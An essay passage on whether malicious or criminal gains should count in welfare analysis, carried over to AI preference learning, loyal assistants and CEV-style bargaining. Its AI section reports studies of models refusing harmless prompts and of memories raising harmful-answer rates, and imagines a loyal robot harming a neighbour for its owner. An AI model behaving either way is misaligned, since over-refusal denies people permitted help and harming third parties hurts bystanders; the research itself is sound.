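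These reasons support forbidding theft without denying that thieves gain from it. A burglar who wants a television can try to buy one, but a sale happens only if the buyer values the set more than the seller does. In our example, the owner wants at least £500 and the burglar would pay at most £200, so they couldn't agree on a price, and the theft moves the set to someone who values it less. *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli 2021) mentions a related result by Curry and Doyle that if offenders can get the same benefits legally, the policy that maximizes welfare with their gains included is the one that minimizes the costs of crime. In those circumstances, an economist can choose the policy without deciding whether burglars' gains matter.

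A sadist has no such alternative if he wants an unwilling victim. In a 1985 passage that Miceli quotes, Shavell wrote that society gives little value to benefits that consist in enjoying the victim's loss, but is more willing to credit ordinary ones, such as reaching a destination on time. On this view, a speeding driver's saved minutes count even though he broke the law. Alvin Klevorick went further in questioning the economic approach. According to *Is There an Economic Theory to Crime?*, a reply to him, he argued that any theory of crime has to use political ideas that economics can't supply, and that economists should allow for a noneconomic concept of the loss from crime.

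### Who has standing?

Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, list criminals among the people whose standing is in doubt, along with foreigners, illegal immigrants and fetuses. They write that people can be given standing by taking part in the decision or by having an analyst count their preferences. If they can't express any, the analyst may count their welfare instead, or somebody they didn't choose may represent them. Whittington and MacRae don't think every such problem has a solution, but they want analysts to address these problems openly. Trumbull (1990), in *Who has standing in cost-benefit analysis?*, tries to resolve particular cases by going back to the value assumptions behind the method.

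Giving a criminal no standing is much more drastic than ignoring his criminal gains. Suppose a town could prevent the burglary with either £50 of razor wire or £400 of lights, but the wire would cause the burglar an injury that he would pay £1,000 to avoid. If he has no standing, the wire is cheaper by £350. If only his gain from the television is left out, the wire costs £1,050 including his injury, and the town should choose the lights. Similarly, Polinsky and Shavell count both the prisoner's suffering and the state's spending as costs of a prison sentence. An analyst who gave prisoners no standing would count only the spending, and so would tend to recommend longer sentences.

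Harsanyi's reason for excluding malice supports the narrower rule. A person who hates others remains a member of the moral community, so his injuries still count. The usual arguments against counting criminal gains don't require the razor wire either.

The best-known of these arguments is in Lewin and Trumbull's *The social value of crime?* (1990). They object to treating criminal law as a set of prices, because the law also expresses and shapes public morality. A conviction carries a stigma that marks the act as forbidden, which a price does not. In a passage Miceli quotes, they say that calling an act criminal is a judgement that it has "no social value". An economist who then counts the offender's gain as a benefit overrules that judgement. Dau-Schmidt's *Sentencing Antitrust Offenders* similarly criticizes economic models of antitrust law for including a benefit to offenders that society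 doesn't share. He defends prison for price-fixers partly because it signals that their conduct is a crime and may change their taste for it.

David Friedman takes the opposite view. In a passage from 2000 that Miceli quotes, he says that if economists first divide people into the deserving and the undeserving, "we are simply assuming our conclusions". Rules against bad people would be efficient by definition, because their losses wouldn't count. An analyst who includes the burglar's gain can compare £500 with £200 and learn that this kind of burglary does more harm than good. If the gain were left out in advance, any act that somebody disliked and the legislature had banned would fail the same test.

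This is a good argument against letting the criminal law settle what counts. It is weaker against excluding malice, since Friedman's rule also includes the moral assumption that every benefit to everyone matters equally. A utilitarian may well accept that assumption but can't derive it from economics.

Some economists give criminal gains an intermediate weight. *Crime and punishment social welfare analysis* assigns different weights to victims, offenders and other citizens. Raising the victims' weight leads to harsher punishments and fewer offences, and raising the offenders' weight has the opposite effect. Miceli cites work by Dharmapala and Garoupa that weights offenders' gains to reflect the lower social value of crimes motivated by hate. Dharmapala and Garoupa's approach is closer to a discount on malice, because it can give a hate crime and a burglary different weights.

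### When the law chooses the criminal

Miceli's own argument for counting gains is about which acts should be crimes. He adapts an example from the economist Ronald Coase, in which a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and each steer destroys $15 of crops. The first steer is worth $40 to the rancher, the second $30, the third $20 and the fourth $10. The best number is three, because the fourth steer would do more damage than it is worth. The net benefit of three steers is $90 − $45 = $45.

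The law could make it an offence to let cattle damage crops. If the fine is $15 a steer, the rancher keeps three steers and pays the fine for each. Or the law could allow straying and make it an offence for the farmer to kill a steer, with a fine equal to the rancher's loss. If the rancher starts with four steers, the farmer kills the one for which the fine is $10 and spares the rest. Three steers remain in both cases, provided that enforcement costs nothing.

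If, instead, the lawbreaker's gains don't count, the government tries to prevent every offence. The results then depend on which man the law treats as the offender.

| What the law forbids | Net benefit if all gains count | Net benefit if the offender's gains are ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Letting cattle damage crops | $45 (three steers) | $0 (no steers) |
| Killing stray cattle | $45 (three steers) | $40 (four steers) |

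Miceli concludes that harm is reciprocal, and that the labels "offender" and "victim" depend on who had the legal right. If so, economists can't use those labels to decide whose gains matter while the legislature is still choosing the law.

This works well for the rancher and the farmer because neither wants the other to lose anything. A cheap fence would let both get what they want. Stopping a sadist also deprives him of something, but a fence wouldn't help him, because he wants the other person to lose. An analyst can identify his gain as malicious without knowing what the law forbids.

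Miceli also discusses civil disobedience, in which people break laws they consider unjust. Suppose a law bars a minority from the public library, and a woman from that minority slips in to read for an afternoon, which is worth £20 to her. The other readers would together pay £5 to keep her out, only because they dislike the minority. If an analyst ignores illegal gains, he counts only the £5, so stricter enforcement looks worthwhile. If he ignores malicious gains instead, enforcement costs her £20 and benefits nobody. Miceli thinks cases like this are a real problem for people who would leave out offenders' gains, but they are a problem only for those who exclude gains because the acts are illegal, not for those who exclude them because they are malicious.

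### Illegal gains and malicious gains

The two kinds of exclusion give different results in three simple cases. The burglar gains £200 and costs the owner £500. An attacker gets £200 worth of pleasure from beating up a victim who would pay £500 to avoid it. Thirty residents would each pay £20, purely out of ill will, to stop a minority family from moving to their town, and living elsewhere would cost the family £500. Assume the town can legally keep the family out.

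| Act | All gains count | Illegal gains ignored | Malicious gains ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | −£300 | −£500 | −£300 |
| Assault for pleasure | −£300 | −£500 | −£500 |
| Keeping the family out | +£100 | +£100 | −£500 |

Ignoring illegal gains does not protect the family, because the residents have broken no law. A utilitarian who excludes malice protects the family but still counts the burglar's use of the television. He can object that the owner loses more than the burglar gains, but this reason is weaker than it looks because the figures are in money, and an extra pound usually does more good for a poor person. If each pound is worth three times as much to the burglar as to the owner, his £200 is worth £600 of hers, and the theft raises total welfare unless his costs and the wider effects of theft outweigh the difference. Those wider effects are large, since people who can't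 keep their belongings spend heavily on guarding them. But a utilitarian who wants to say that theft is wrong even without those effects needs a reason other than the exclusion of malice.

Measuring preferences in money also gives some people's malice more weight than others'. One rich resident who would pay £600 to keep the family out adds as much to the total as all thirty neighbours combined. A sum that gave each person's preferences equal weight would avoid this, though enough neighbours could still outweigh the family.

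The residents could pay the family £550 to live elsewhere, and everyone would then be better off by their own standards. Chang's priority for the Pareto principle would allow that bargain if the family freely accepted. But cost-benefit analysis recommends keeping the family out even if they are paid nothing, because the residents *could* compensate them and still be ahead. Malice then determines who bears a loss, which Chang's rule was meant to prevent.

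American courts have dealt with similar cases. The clearest statement is in *Palmore v. Sidoti*, the 1984 custody case about a mother's interracial marriage, where the Supreme Court said of private biases that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". Chang cites two earlier housing decisions. In *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), the Court struck down laws that forbade black people to live in white neighbourhoods. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), it held that states may not enforce racially restrictive covenants, which are agreements between owners not to let people of another race have their property. If a buyer pays extra for a house with such a covenant to keep his neighbours white, an economist could measure that extra amount as accurately as the price of a garden, but after *Shelley* a court may not enforce the covenant for him.

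These decisions interpret a constitution that limits what governments may do, so they don't show that satisfying a bias has no value. They also concern race, so a judge could accept all of them without taking a view on a neighbour's purely personal spite.

The word "indirectly" makes the rule in *Palmore* broader than a filter on malicious preferences. Suppose hostile neighbours would bully a child if she stayed with her mother. A utilitarian who gave the neighbours' wishes no weight would still count the child's misery, and might move her to prevent it. The bullies would then get their way because of the harm they threatened to do. Under *Palmore*, a judge may not let their bias have that effect. A utilitarian could support the same rule because yielding to threats encourages more of them, but he would have to show that the benefit of preventing those threats outweighs the child's suffering.

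## Can an AI system recognise malice in what people choose and say?

The hostility of the thirty residents who would pay to keep a family out of town is an assumption of the example, but real people's motives have to be inferred. Like an official who applies an input filter, an AI system that leaves malice out has to work out how much of each wish is malicious. It has to judge this from what people choose, how they rate its answers and what they ask for.

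### How systems learn what people want

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns by trial and error to get high scores. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding a reward function that would explain people's actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance and scenery, then used the estimates to recommend better routes.

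Developers of chatbots rely more on ratings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model that predicts these picks, then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Once the chatbot is in use, people also tell it directly what they want.

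Researchers often treat all this behaviour as noisy evidence of one underlying utility function. In the most common model, which Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the probability that someone makes choice *c* is

$$P(c) \propto e^{\beta\, U(c)}$$

where $U(c)$ is the expected utility of the choice and β is how reliably the person picks the best option. If β is zero, he chooses at random.

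### The noisy shop

Suppose Simon pays the council 5 units to move a noisy shop that belongs to his rival, Tessa. He may value only the quiet, at 6 units, or he may value the quiet at 1 and Tessa's loss at 5. If Tessa loses 4 units by moving, Simon's coefficient of concern for her in the second case is −1.25.

| | Simon wants quiet | Simon hates Tessa |
|---|---|---|
| Full utility of the move | 6 | 6 |
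| Censored utility of the move | 6 | 1 |
| Net gain from paying 5 for the move | 1 | 1 |
| Net gain from paying 3 for soundproofing | 3 | −2 |

Both versions of Simon pay for the move, and by the formula above they are equally likely to do so, so the system couldn't tell them apart even after seeing the same choice a thousand times. But leaving aside the payment, which the council can spend on someone else, the move raises the censored total by 6 − 4 = 2 units if Simon wants quiet and lowers it by 3 if he hates Tessa.

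Suppose the council also offers to soundproof Simon's house for 3 units, which would give him the same quiet and harm nobody. If Simon wants quiet, he will probably take the offer, but if he hates Tessa, he will probably still pay for the move. With β at 1, the Simon who wants quiet chooses soundproofing 84% of the time and the Simon who hates Tessa 4%, so seeing him choose it multiplies the odds in favour of the innocent explanation by 24. We could learn more by varying the price. If Tessa's loss is worth *m* to Simon and his two reasons add up to 6, he prefers soundproofing at price *p* whenever *m* is less than 5 − *p*. The highest price he would accept is therefore 5 − *m*, from which we can work out how much of his wish is about Tessa.

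It doesn't show that this part is malicious, because Simon, like Carl, may want his rival's customers. The council could test for malice by offering to move the rival to a distant street where she would earn more. Simon would be delighted if he were greedy, but would rather she stayed if he were malicious.

If Simon knows about the filter, he may hide his motive. He loses nothing by saying that quiet is worth 6 to him, or by lying in answer to a hypothetical question about soundproofing. A real offer is harder to cheat, because if he lies he pays 3 units for something worth 1 to him and Tessa stays where she is. He might still lie if the system will use this choice to judge his later requests. Lying would leave him 3 units worse off now than paying for the move, but it may get several of his hostile wishes counted in full later.

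### What behaviour can't settle

The soundproofing test assumes that Simon chooses roughly what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much depends on such assumptions. They divided a person's behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into actions, mistakes included. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

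Simon's choices therefore fit a man who hates Tessa and acts sensibly, but they also fit a man who wants nothing and acts from habit, or one who adores Tessa, loathes quiet and always does the opposite of what would satisfy him. The last man's utility function is the first man's with the sign reversed, so his coefficient for Tessa is positive. Offering him more choices won't reveal the difference, because he will again choose the opposite of what he wants.

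Simplicity doesn't rule out the third story, because reversing both the reward function and the planner adds only two minus signs to the description. The simplest explanations also tend to be empty, like the story about habit. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They thought people must already share some such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's motives.

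The amount of malice a system finds therefore depends partly on what its designers assumed. If they assumed that people generally mean well, the system might attribute Simon's refusal of soundproofing to a dislike of building work, even if he refused out of malice.

Later researchers have looked for weaker assumptions and better tests. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who repeatedly choose among options with uncertain payoffs and may misperceive the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a user mistakes a fifth of its failures for successes. He will behave exactly like a user who sees results accurately and whose option succeeds 60% of the time, so watching him for longer won't reveal the mistake. But if the bias is confirmation bias, which makes people discount bad news about options they already favour, an observer can expose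 it by making the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give the option up, while a biased user who is already confident in it will probably keep choosing it. As with the soundproofing, the observer learns by changing the choice rather than watching more of the same choices. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on what the user already believes.

The strength of a preference is harder to infer than its direction. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), if we know only that someone is gradually learning to choose well, we can infer which action he prefers in each situation but nothing general about how he ranks the rest. That is too little information for a filter, which has to subtract the right amount from Simon's 6 units.

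### What happens when ratings are pooled

Chatbot developers usually combine ratings from many people without recording who gave them or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They proved that the standard method then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average.

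Suppose 100 people compare a joke that humiliates a minority with a harmless one. Sixty of them prefer the cruel joke by 1 unit each, purely because it hurts the minority. The other forty belong to the minority, and the cruel joke leaves each of them 10 units worse off. The cruel joke wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on them scores it higher. A utilitarian who counted the malice in full would still choose the harmless joke, because the cruel one changes the total by 60 − 400 = −340. Pooled ratings can therefore protect victims even less than a utilitarian sum that includes malicious preferences. The comparisons would also be identical if the sixty had preferred the same joke because it was shorter, so the model could not detect malice from them alone.

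Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) points out that leaving out an important influence on people's behaviour causes a bias that more data doesn't shrink. Each rating is also ambiguous. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't separate what raters value from how much attention they paid and which answer they pick by default. Someone who chose a cruel joke over a kinder one may have enjoyed it, or may have skimmed both and picked the first.

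Developers can recover some of the missing information by changing how they question raters. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a question on which anonymous raters split evenly. The raters may form two settled camps, they may all be choosing at random, or they may all have wanted to say "neither". Asking each person twice reveals the camps, because people in a settled camp repeat their answers, and an option to abstain reveals the "neither" group. These methods would show that the sixty raters have a stable preference for the cruel joke, but not whether they like it for its cruelty or its length. To find that out, someone would have to offer them a short joke that hurts nobody.

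Raters' hostility may affect the results less than the example suggests, because developers often ask raters to judge answers by a particular standard, such as harmfulness. A rater who despises the minority can still do that honestly. But his rating is then a judgement about harm, and Tan and colleagues object to treating such judgements as people's overall preferences.

### Reading intent in a request

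A request can reveal a motive that a choice would hide, as when someone asks how to get a neighbour's shop closed "so she loses everything". Most requests are less candid, and people often disagree about the motives behind them. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected 1,275 prompts that automatic classifiers had found hard to judge. Annotators read each prompt, wrote down what they thought the user wanted, and rated it as safe or harmful. Where more than one person rated a prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Two people's descriptions of the user's intent had an average similarity score of 0.62, compared with 0.50 between the human descriptions and those written by a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Training small models on the human descriptions made them better at classifying harmful prompts, so the descriptions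 do contain useful information.

However, a fraudster may want only money, so a classifier that correctly flagged his request would still be the wrong tool for a filter that excludes only ill will.

Systems also mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models consistently refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older set of innocent questions that sound alarming, and between 15.2% and 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts. On a third set, OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%.

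A system may refuse a request because it misjudged the user's intent or because the information is dangerous whoever asks for it. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, separated these explanations. They gave each of 398 harmful-looking requests, such as how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, an innocent purpose, such as coursework in marketing, and listed the harmless information the user would need for it. The 14 models tested supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of that information when they saw only the request, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the request also stated the purpose. Much of the shortfall without a stated purpose therefore came from misjudged intent.

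That helps the marketing student, but a malicious user could type the same sentence. The experiment was designed to include only innocent users, so it doesn't measure how often a false explanation would work. A chatbot also usually can't test an explanation by making a real offer, such as soundproofing, but it can sometimes supply what the stated purpose requires and leave out what only a malicious user would want.

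### Learning from a hostile user

A system that remembers one person for months has more evidence of his motives than a single request provides. It may also adopt his point of view. There is little direct evidence on whether a system personalized to a hostile user reproduces his hostility.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five language models memories of ordinary conversations about hobbies, work and daily routines, and then sent them harmful requests. The memories contained nothing hostile, but they raised the rate of harmful answers by 15.8% to 243.7%, depending on the model and the memory software. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 14.5% to between 24.5% and 29.3%. In a further test with that model, the rate rose mainly when the memories were on a theme related to the request, apparently because they made the request seem reasonable. Similarly,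 a long record of a quarrel with Tessa might make a plan to ruin her seem understandable, when a filter should treat that record as evidence of malice. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, adjusted models' language to each user's sensitivity to toxic content. Their methods brought the output between 28% and 47% closer to the users' own levels. Systems can evidently adapt to how much toxic content a person tolerates, but tolerating it is different from wanting a particular person to suffer.

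Researchers could test this directly with the noisy shop by creating two users with the same tastes and the same complaint about noise, one of whom has often told the system how much he hates Tessa. They would then ask for advice as each user and compare how often the system recommended moving her shop when soundproofing would have been cheaper.

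## What weight should users' wishes to harm others carry in an AI's aggregate?

Suppose tests like the soundproofing offer worked and showed that Simon hated Tessa. An AI system's designers would still have to decide whether an assistant should help Simon when he asks it to harm her, and how much his hatred should count when a system adds up everyone's wishes, for instance to decide where noisy shops may trade.

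Whether an assistant should help with a request is a separate question from how much weight the user's wish should carry. An assistant might refuse to write a false complaint about Tessa's shop while the town's system, which learns from what residents pay for, still counts 6 units in favour of moving the shop. A system that gave Simon's hatred no weight might still help him write a truthful complaint, because the noise bothers other people too. An assistant should refuse to help a fraudster even if he bears his victims no ill will.

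Gabriel (2020) raises both issues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Because people might use AI to harm others, he suggests that designers could limit what it may do, out of respect for basic rights or for the interests of sentient beings. Such a limit would be an output filter. He also asks whether a system that learns values from large amounts of data should learn from everybody or exclude people who are manifestly unethical. Excluding those people, like giving criminals no standing, is much cruder than excluding malice, because it would also exclude Simon's harmless wish for quiet.

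### Taking people's wishes as they stand

The main attraction of giving wishes to harm others full weight is that designers don't have to judge anyone's preferences. Stuart Russell's first principle for AI is that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he restates this principle and calls for technologies that respond to human values and needs "whatever they are", which, taken literally, includes malicious ones.

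In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that machines can learn what people want without picking up their vices. In his example, a robot in a vegetarian household learns to predict what the family wants to eat without becoming a vegetarian, as a chef learns to cook dishes he would never order himself. For the same reason, he says, a well-designed machine could study sadistic demons without behaving like them.

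The comparison works for food because one customer can have a steak while another has a salad, but it fails when a customer asks for someone else's dinner to be thrown away. A machine that served a town of sadists could hurt their victim without any cruelty of its own, just by adding up their wishes accurately.

Gabriel's objection is more general. He argues that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people choose, because people can be mistaken. Designers who let a system learn its values from data still make a moral judgement, because they have to decide whose behaviour it learns from. Designers who give malice full weight make one too. They have decided that Simon's hatred is a reason to move Tessa's shop, and she could fairly ask them to defend that decision.

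They might answer that counting everyone's wishes equally is the only fair rule. A commenter on *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, a review of Russell's book, disagrees. If cats ultimately wanted to torture every other species forever, the commenter wouldn't give that wish equal weight in decisions. The commenter wants all beings to have good lives, which is different from giving them all an equal say in how everyone lives. Hare would reply that a cat whose deepest wish is frustrated doesn't have a good life. But he would then have to say that the other species owe the cats something for not being tortured.

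### Russell's thumb on the scales

Russell's proposal departs from his first principle. The slides for his 2019 talk *Provably Beneficial AI* include the instruction to "zero out negative-altruism preferences", with sadism, pride (pleasure in being ahead of someone) and envy as examples. His book is more careful. After citing Harsanyi's argument from goodwill, Russell says it seems reasonable for designers to put a cautious thumb on the scales of justice. He suggests giving pride and envy "little or no weight", then describes some difficulties.

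Russell says in a note that his approach doesn't assume any one moral theory is correct. It can serve people who care about equality as well as people who wish nobody cared about it. Giving malicious preferences zero weight is an exception to that neutrality, and he gives no argument for it beyond Harsanyi's.

The exception could matter a good deal, because he thinks negative altruism is far more common than one might expect. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and a child in a flood. When Sachs said that he must be very sad, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Imagine a relief agency whose AI system sends help first to whoever is worst off. If the system counts the farmer's pleasure in full, he may seem to be coping well and be helped last.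 Excluding his malice would benefit him, because the system would then rank him as someone who has lost nearly everything.

One of Russell's difficulties is that a coefficient of concern is a net figure, in which affection can hide envy. His formula for Alice's utility, leaving out pride, is

$$U_A = w_A + C\,w_B - E\,(w_B - w_A) = (1+E)\,w_A + (C-E)\,w_B$$

where *C* is how much she cares about Bob and *E* is how much she envies him. Suppose *C* is 0.5 and *E* is 0.25. Her utility is then 1.25 units for each unit of her own welfare and 0.25 for each unit of his, so she would give up 1 unit to bring him 5. A second Alice, who envies nobody and has a *C* of 0.2, would make exactly the same trade. No choice between her own welfare and Bob's can tell the two women apart.

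A system that removes envy needs to determine which of the two cases describes Alice. If Bob cares only about himself, each unit of his welfare adds 1.5 to the filtered total in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Suppose a scheme would give Bob 10 units and take 13 from a stranger. The system should approve the scheme in the first case, where Bob's gain adds 15 to the total, and reject it in the second, where his gain adds only 12. If the system counted no preferences about other people, it could reject the scheme without information about Alice's feelings, because Bob's gain would add only 10.

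*Combining individual preference utility functions*, a post from 2019, sets out the same two options for adding up a whole population's preferences. Designers could remove every preference about other people, but they would lose the wish that others have basic human rights. Or they could remove only the "anti-altruistic components". The post suggests the second option as a possible compromise that most people might accept in a negotiation, because they tend to care more about their own lives than about controlling anyone else's. This is Goodin's reciprocal forbearance again, and it has the same weakness concerning persistent minorities.

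The post and Russell disagree about whether a wish for retribution should count. Russell would replace revenge with a policy that weighs the harm to the offender against the benefits of deterrence and prevention. The post would also count retribution on behalf of a victim, though not the public's wish for abstract justice. If Ruth counts as a victim, the post would include her wish that Leo be punished and Russell would not. But her wish alone would rarely change the sentence. Leo's second ten years in prison harm him by 10 units and prevent only 4 units of harm, so Ruth's satisfaction would have to exceed 0.6 units a year to justify them.

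### A loyal assistant

So far each person's utility has had the same weight, but nobody would buy an assistant that worked this way. In Russell's story, Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently and leaves. Russell concludes that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid.

Loyalty makes her malice more dangerous. Suppose Robbie multiplies Harriet's utility by *L* and leaves everyone else's as it is. If she has a coefficient of −0.2 toward her neighbour, who doesn't care about her either way, Robbie maximizes

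$$L\,(w_H - 0.2\,w_N) + w_N = L\,w_H + (1 - 0.2L)\,w_N$$

With equal weights, the neighbour's welfare would count for 0.8. At *L* = 5 it counts for 0, and at *L* = 10 it counts for −1, so Robbie would break the neighbour's windows even if it did Harriet herself no good. One moderately hostile owner can therefore bring a victim's weight to zero if the machine is loyal enough to her, whereas it took 100 mild sadists in the earlier example.

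If Harriet's ill will has zero weight, the neighbour's welfare counts for 1 however loyal Robbie is, and Robbie would never harm the neighbour merely to please Harriet. But Robbie would still harm the neighbour for Harriet's convenience. At *L* = 10, saving Harriet 1 unit of trouble would justify reducing the neighbour's welfare by 9. Personal assistants therefore also need an output filter, such as the limits Gabriel suggests.

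Gabriel also explains why output filters may be hard to build. Because reinforcement learning maximizes a score, it is easier to align with theories that call for maximizing something, like utilitarianism, than with theories of rights. The most promising way he found to combine reinforcement learning with rights was to have a system maximize its score within fixed constraints. But designers have to specify the constraints completely in advance, and the systems he describes tend to satisfy them only approximately. An input filter fits this kind of training better because designers can apply it by changing the score, though they still need to know how much of the score comes from malice.

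### Discounts that come from doubt

A designer can end up giving malice a reduced weight without believing that it deserves one. The commonest reason would be doubt about a user's motive. Moving Tessa's shop is worth 6 units to Simon if he wants quiet, and 1 unit after filtering if he hates her. If the probability that he hates her is *q*, the expected filtered value of the move is

$$6(1-q) + 1 \cdot q = 6 - 5q$$

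Tessa loses 4 units by moving, so the system should move her only if *q* is below 0.4. The result is the same as if Simon were known to hate her and the system counted his hatred at a fraction 1 − *q* of its strength. As the evidence about Simon improves, this discount either shrinks to nothing or grows to complete exclusion. Meanwhile, if he is innocent, the discount treats him unfairly, because his wish for quiet counts for less than his neighbours' wishes do.

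The other source is doubt about ethics. Russell describes a proposal to give each moral theory a probability and choose whatever has the highest expected moral value. Designers who gave Hare a one in ten chance of being right, and Harsanyi the remaining nine, would count malice at a tenth of its strength. Better evidence about Simon wouldn't change that figure. Russell is unsure whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories as we do to tomorrow's weather. He also thinks we have to work out which theories have unacceptable consequences before we entrust momentous decisions to machines.

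His caution seems right here. At a tenth of full weight, 1,000 of the mild sadists would bring a victim's weight to zero. There might never be 1,000 people in a council's area who wished the same person ill, but there could easily be that many among the users of a system that served a whole country. The discount would fail in the largest systems, where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Bargaining with people who want others hurt

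A system could look for an outcome that everyone's representatives would accept instead of adding up wishes. Cederborg argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this can give enormous power to whoever most wants to hurt others, even though it sounds safer for minorities because each of them is represented.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). People might still disagree, so in the version Cederborg criticizes, a delegate represents each person's extrapolated wishes, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. They have to bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance proportional to its votes, although no lottery is ever held. Without this rule, a narrow majority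 could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Suppose there are 100 delegates, and one of them represents a fanatic who thinks that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer.

| Outcome | Each of the 99 others | The fanatic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Lesser punishment | −5 | 2 | −493 |
| Maximum punishment | −1,000 | 100 | −98,900 |

The bargaining then goes as follows.

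1. If the delegates reach no agreement, 99 vote for the good future and the fanatic's delegate votes for maximum punishment.
2. The others must treat this as a 1% chance of maximum punishment. Their expected utility is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.01 each.
3. The fanatic's expected utility is 0.01 × 100 = 1.
4. Lesser punishment gives the others −5 and the fanatic 2. Everyone does better than with no agreement, so the delegates can all vote for it.

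The fanatic wouldn't accept the good future, because it gives him less than he expects from the lottery, so 99 people who wanted a good future agree to be punished. A utilitarian who added up all 100 people's preferences, malice included, would have chosen the good future by a huge margin. The sum counts the fanatic's wish by how much it matters to him, while this kind of bargaining gives far more weight to how much it would harm everyone else.

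The same thing can happen on a small scale. A commenter suggests an example with five people, some cake and a spanking. If the cake is worth 1 unit to each of four people, and the fifth would rather see them spanked, they face a 20% chance of a spanking that costs them *h* units each. Their expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2*h*, so if the spanking is more than four times as bad as the cake is good, they would rather give up the cake. In general, when a fraction *p* of the delegates want to hurt the rest, the others would give up everything good once

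$$h > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For *p* = 1% the threshold is 99. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note, reproduced in a comment on Cederborg's post, that used almost the same numbers. He wrote that if 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they can take the entire future. He concluded that negotiations shouldn't start from the lottery.

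Cederborg imagines a man who wants everyone else punished but would accept extra resources instead. The more cruelly he wants to treat the others, the more he can demand. With the figures in the table, each of the 99 others would give up to 10.01 units of the good future's value to avoid the lottery. If the worst he wanted were only −100 for each of them, they would give up no more than 1.01.

### Would the fanatics still be there?

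Several people have replied that the fanatics are imaginary. One commenter on the post guesses that nobody would still want eternal torture for others after proper reflection. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues similarly that Putin probably enjoys adoration and respect, which don't require his admirers to suffer, and probably doesn't love lying or having to dispose of disloyal generals. If so, much of the harm he does is a means to something else, and he would have no use for it if he were secure.

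Althaus is less hopeful in *David Althaus's Shortform*. He points out that fanatical ideologies forbid their followers to question them and treat doubt as evil, so they may survive a long period of reflection. The malice of someone like Edgar, who has thought about it and approves of it, may survive too.

Cederborg adds a case in which better information makes someone want to harm others. Todd and Jeff both campaign against cruelty to animals. Todd wants the cruelty to stop. Jeff assumes that everyone would agree with him if they knew how farms treated animals. When he learns that many people know and still want meat, he decides that they deserve to be punished. Nobody could tell the two men apart in an ordinary political debate, but in the negotiation Jeff would have far more influence than Todd, and might have more than a large number of Todds.

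The answer also depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. The commenter also replies that future minds may be capable of happiness about as intense as their suffering. In the example, the fanatic's worst outcome might then be only −1 for each of the others. The lottery would be worth 0.98 to them, and they would give up almost nothing to avoid it. The commenter's claim would solve the problem if it were true, but it is a guess about minds that don't exist yet. Cederborg expects the opposite, because a very capable AI trying to horrify a particular person would be good at it.

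Even if all the fanatics disappeared, the rule would still give the most leverage to whoever among the rest had the strongest wish to hurt others. Cederborg thinks it is a bad sign that nobody noticed this for years.

### A veto over other people's wishes about you

Cederborg proposes limiting which wishes the delegates may represent. A preference about a particular person, Steve, would count only if it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approved of counting it. The fanatic's delegate could then no longer threaten anyone with maximum punishment, and the delegates would choose the good future.

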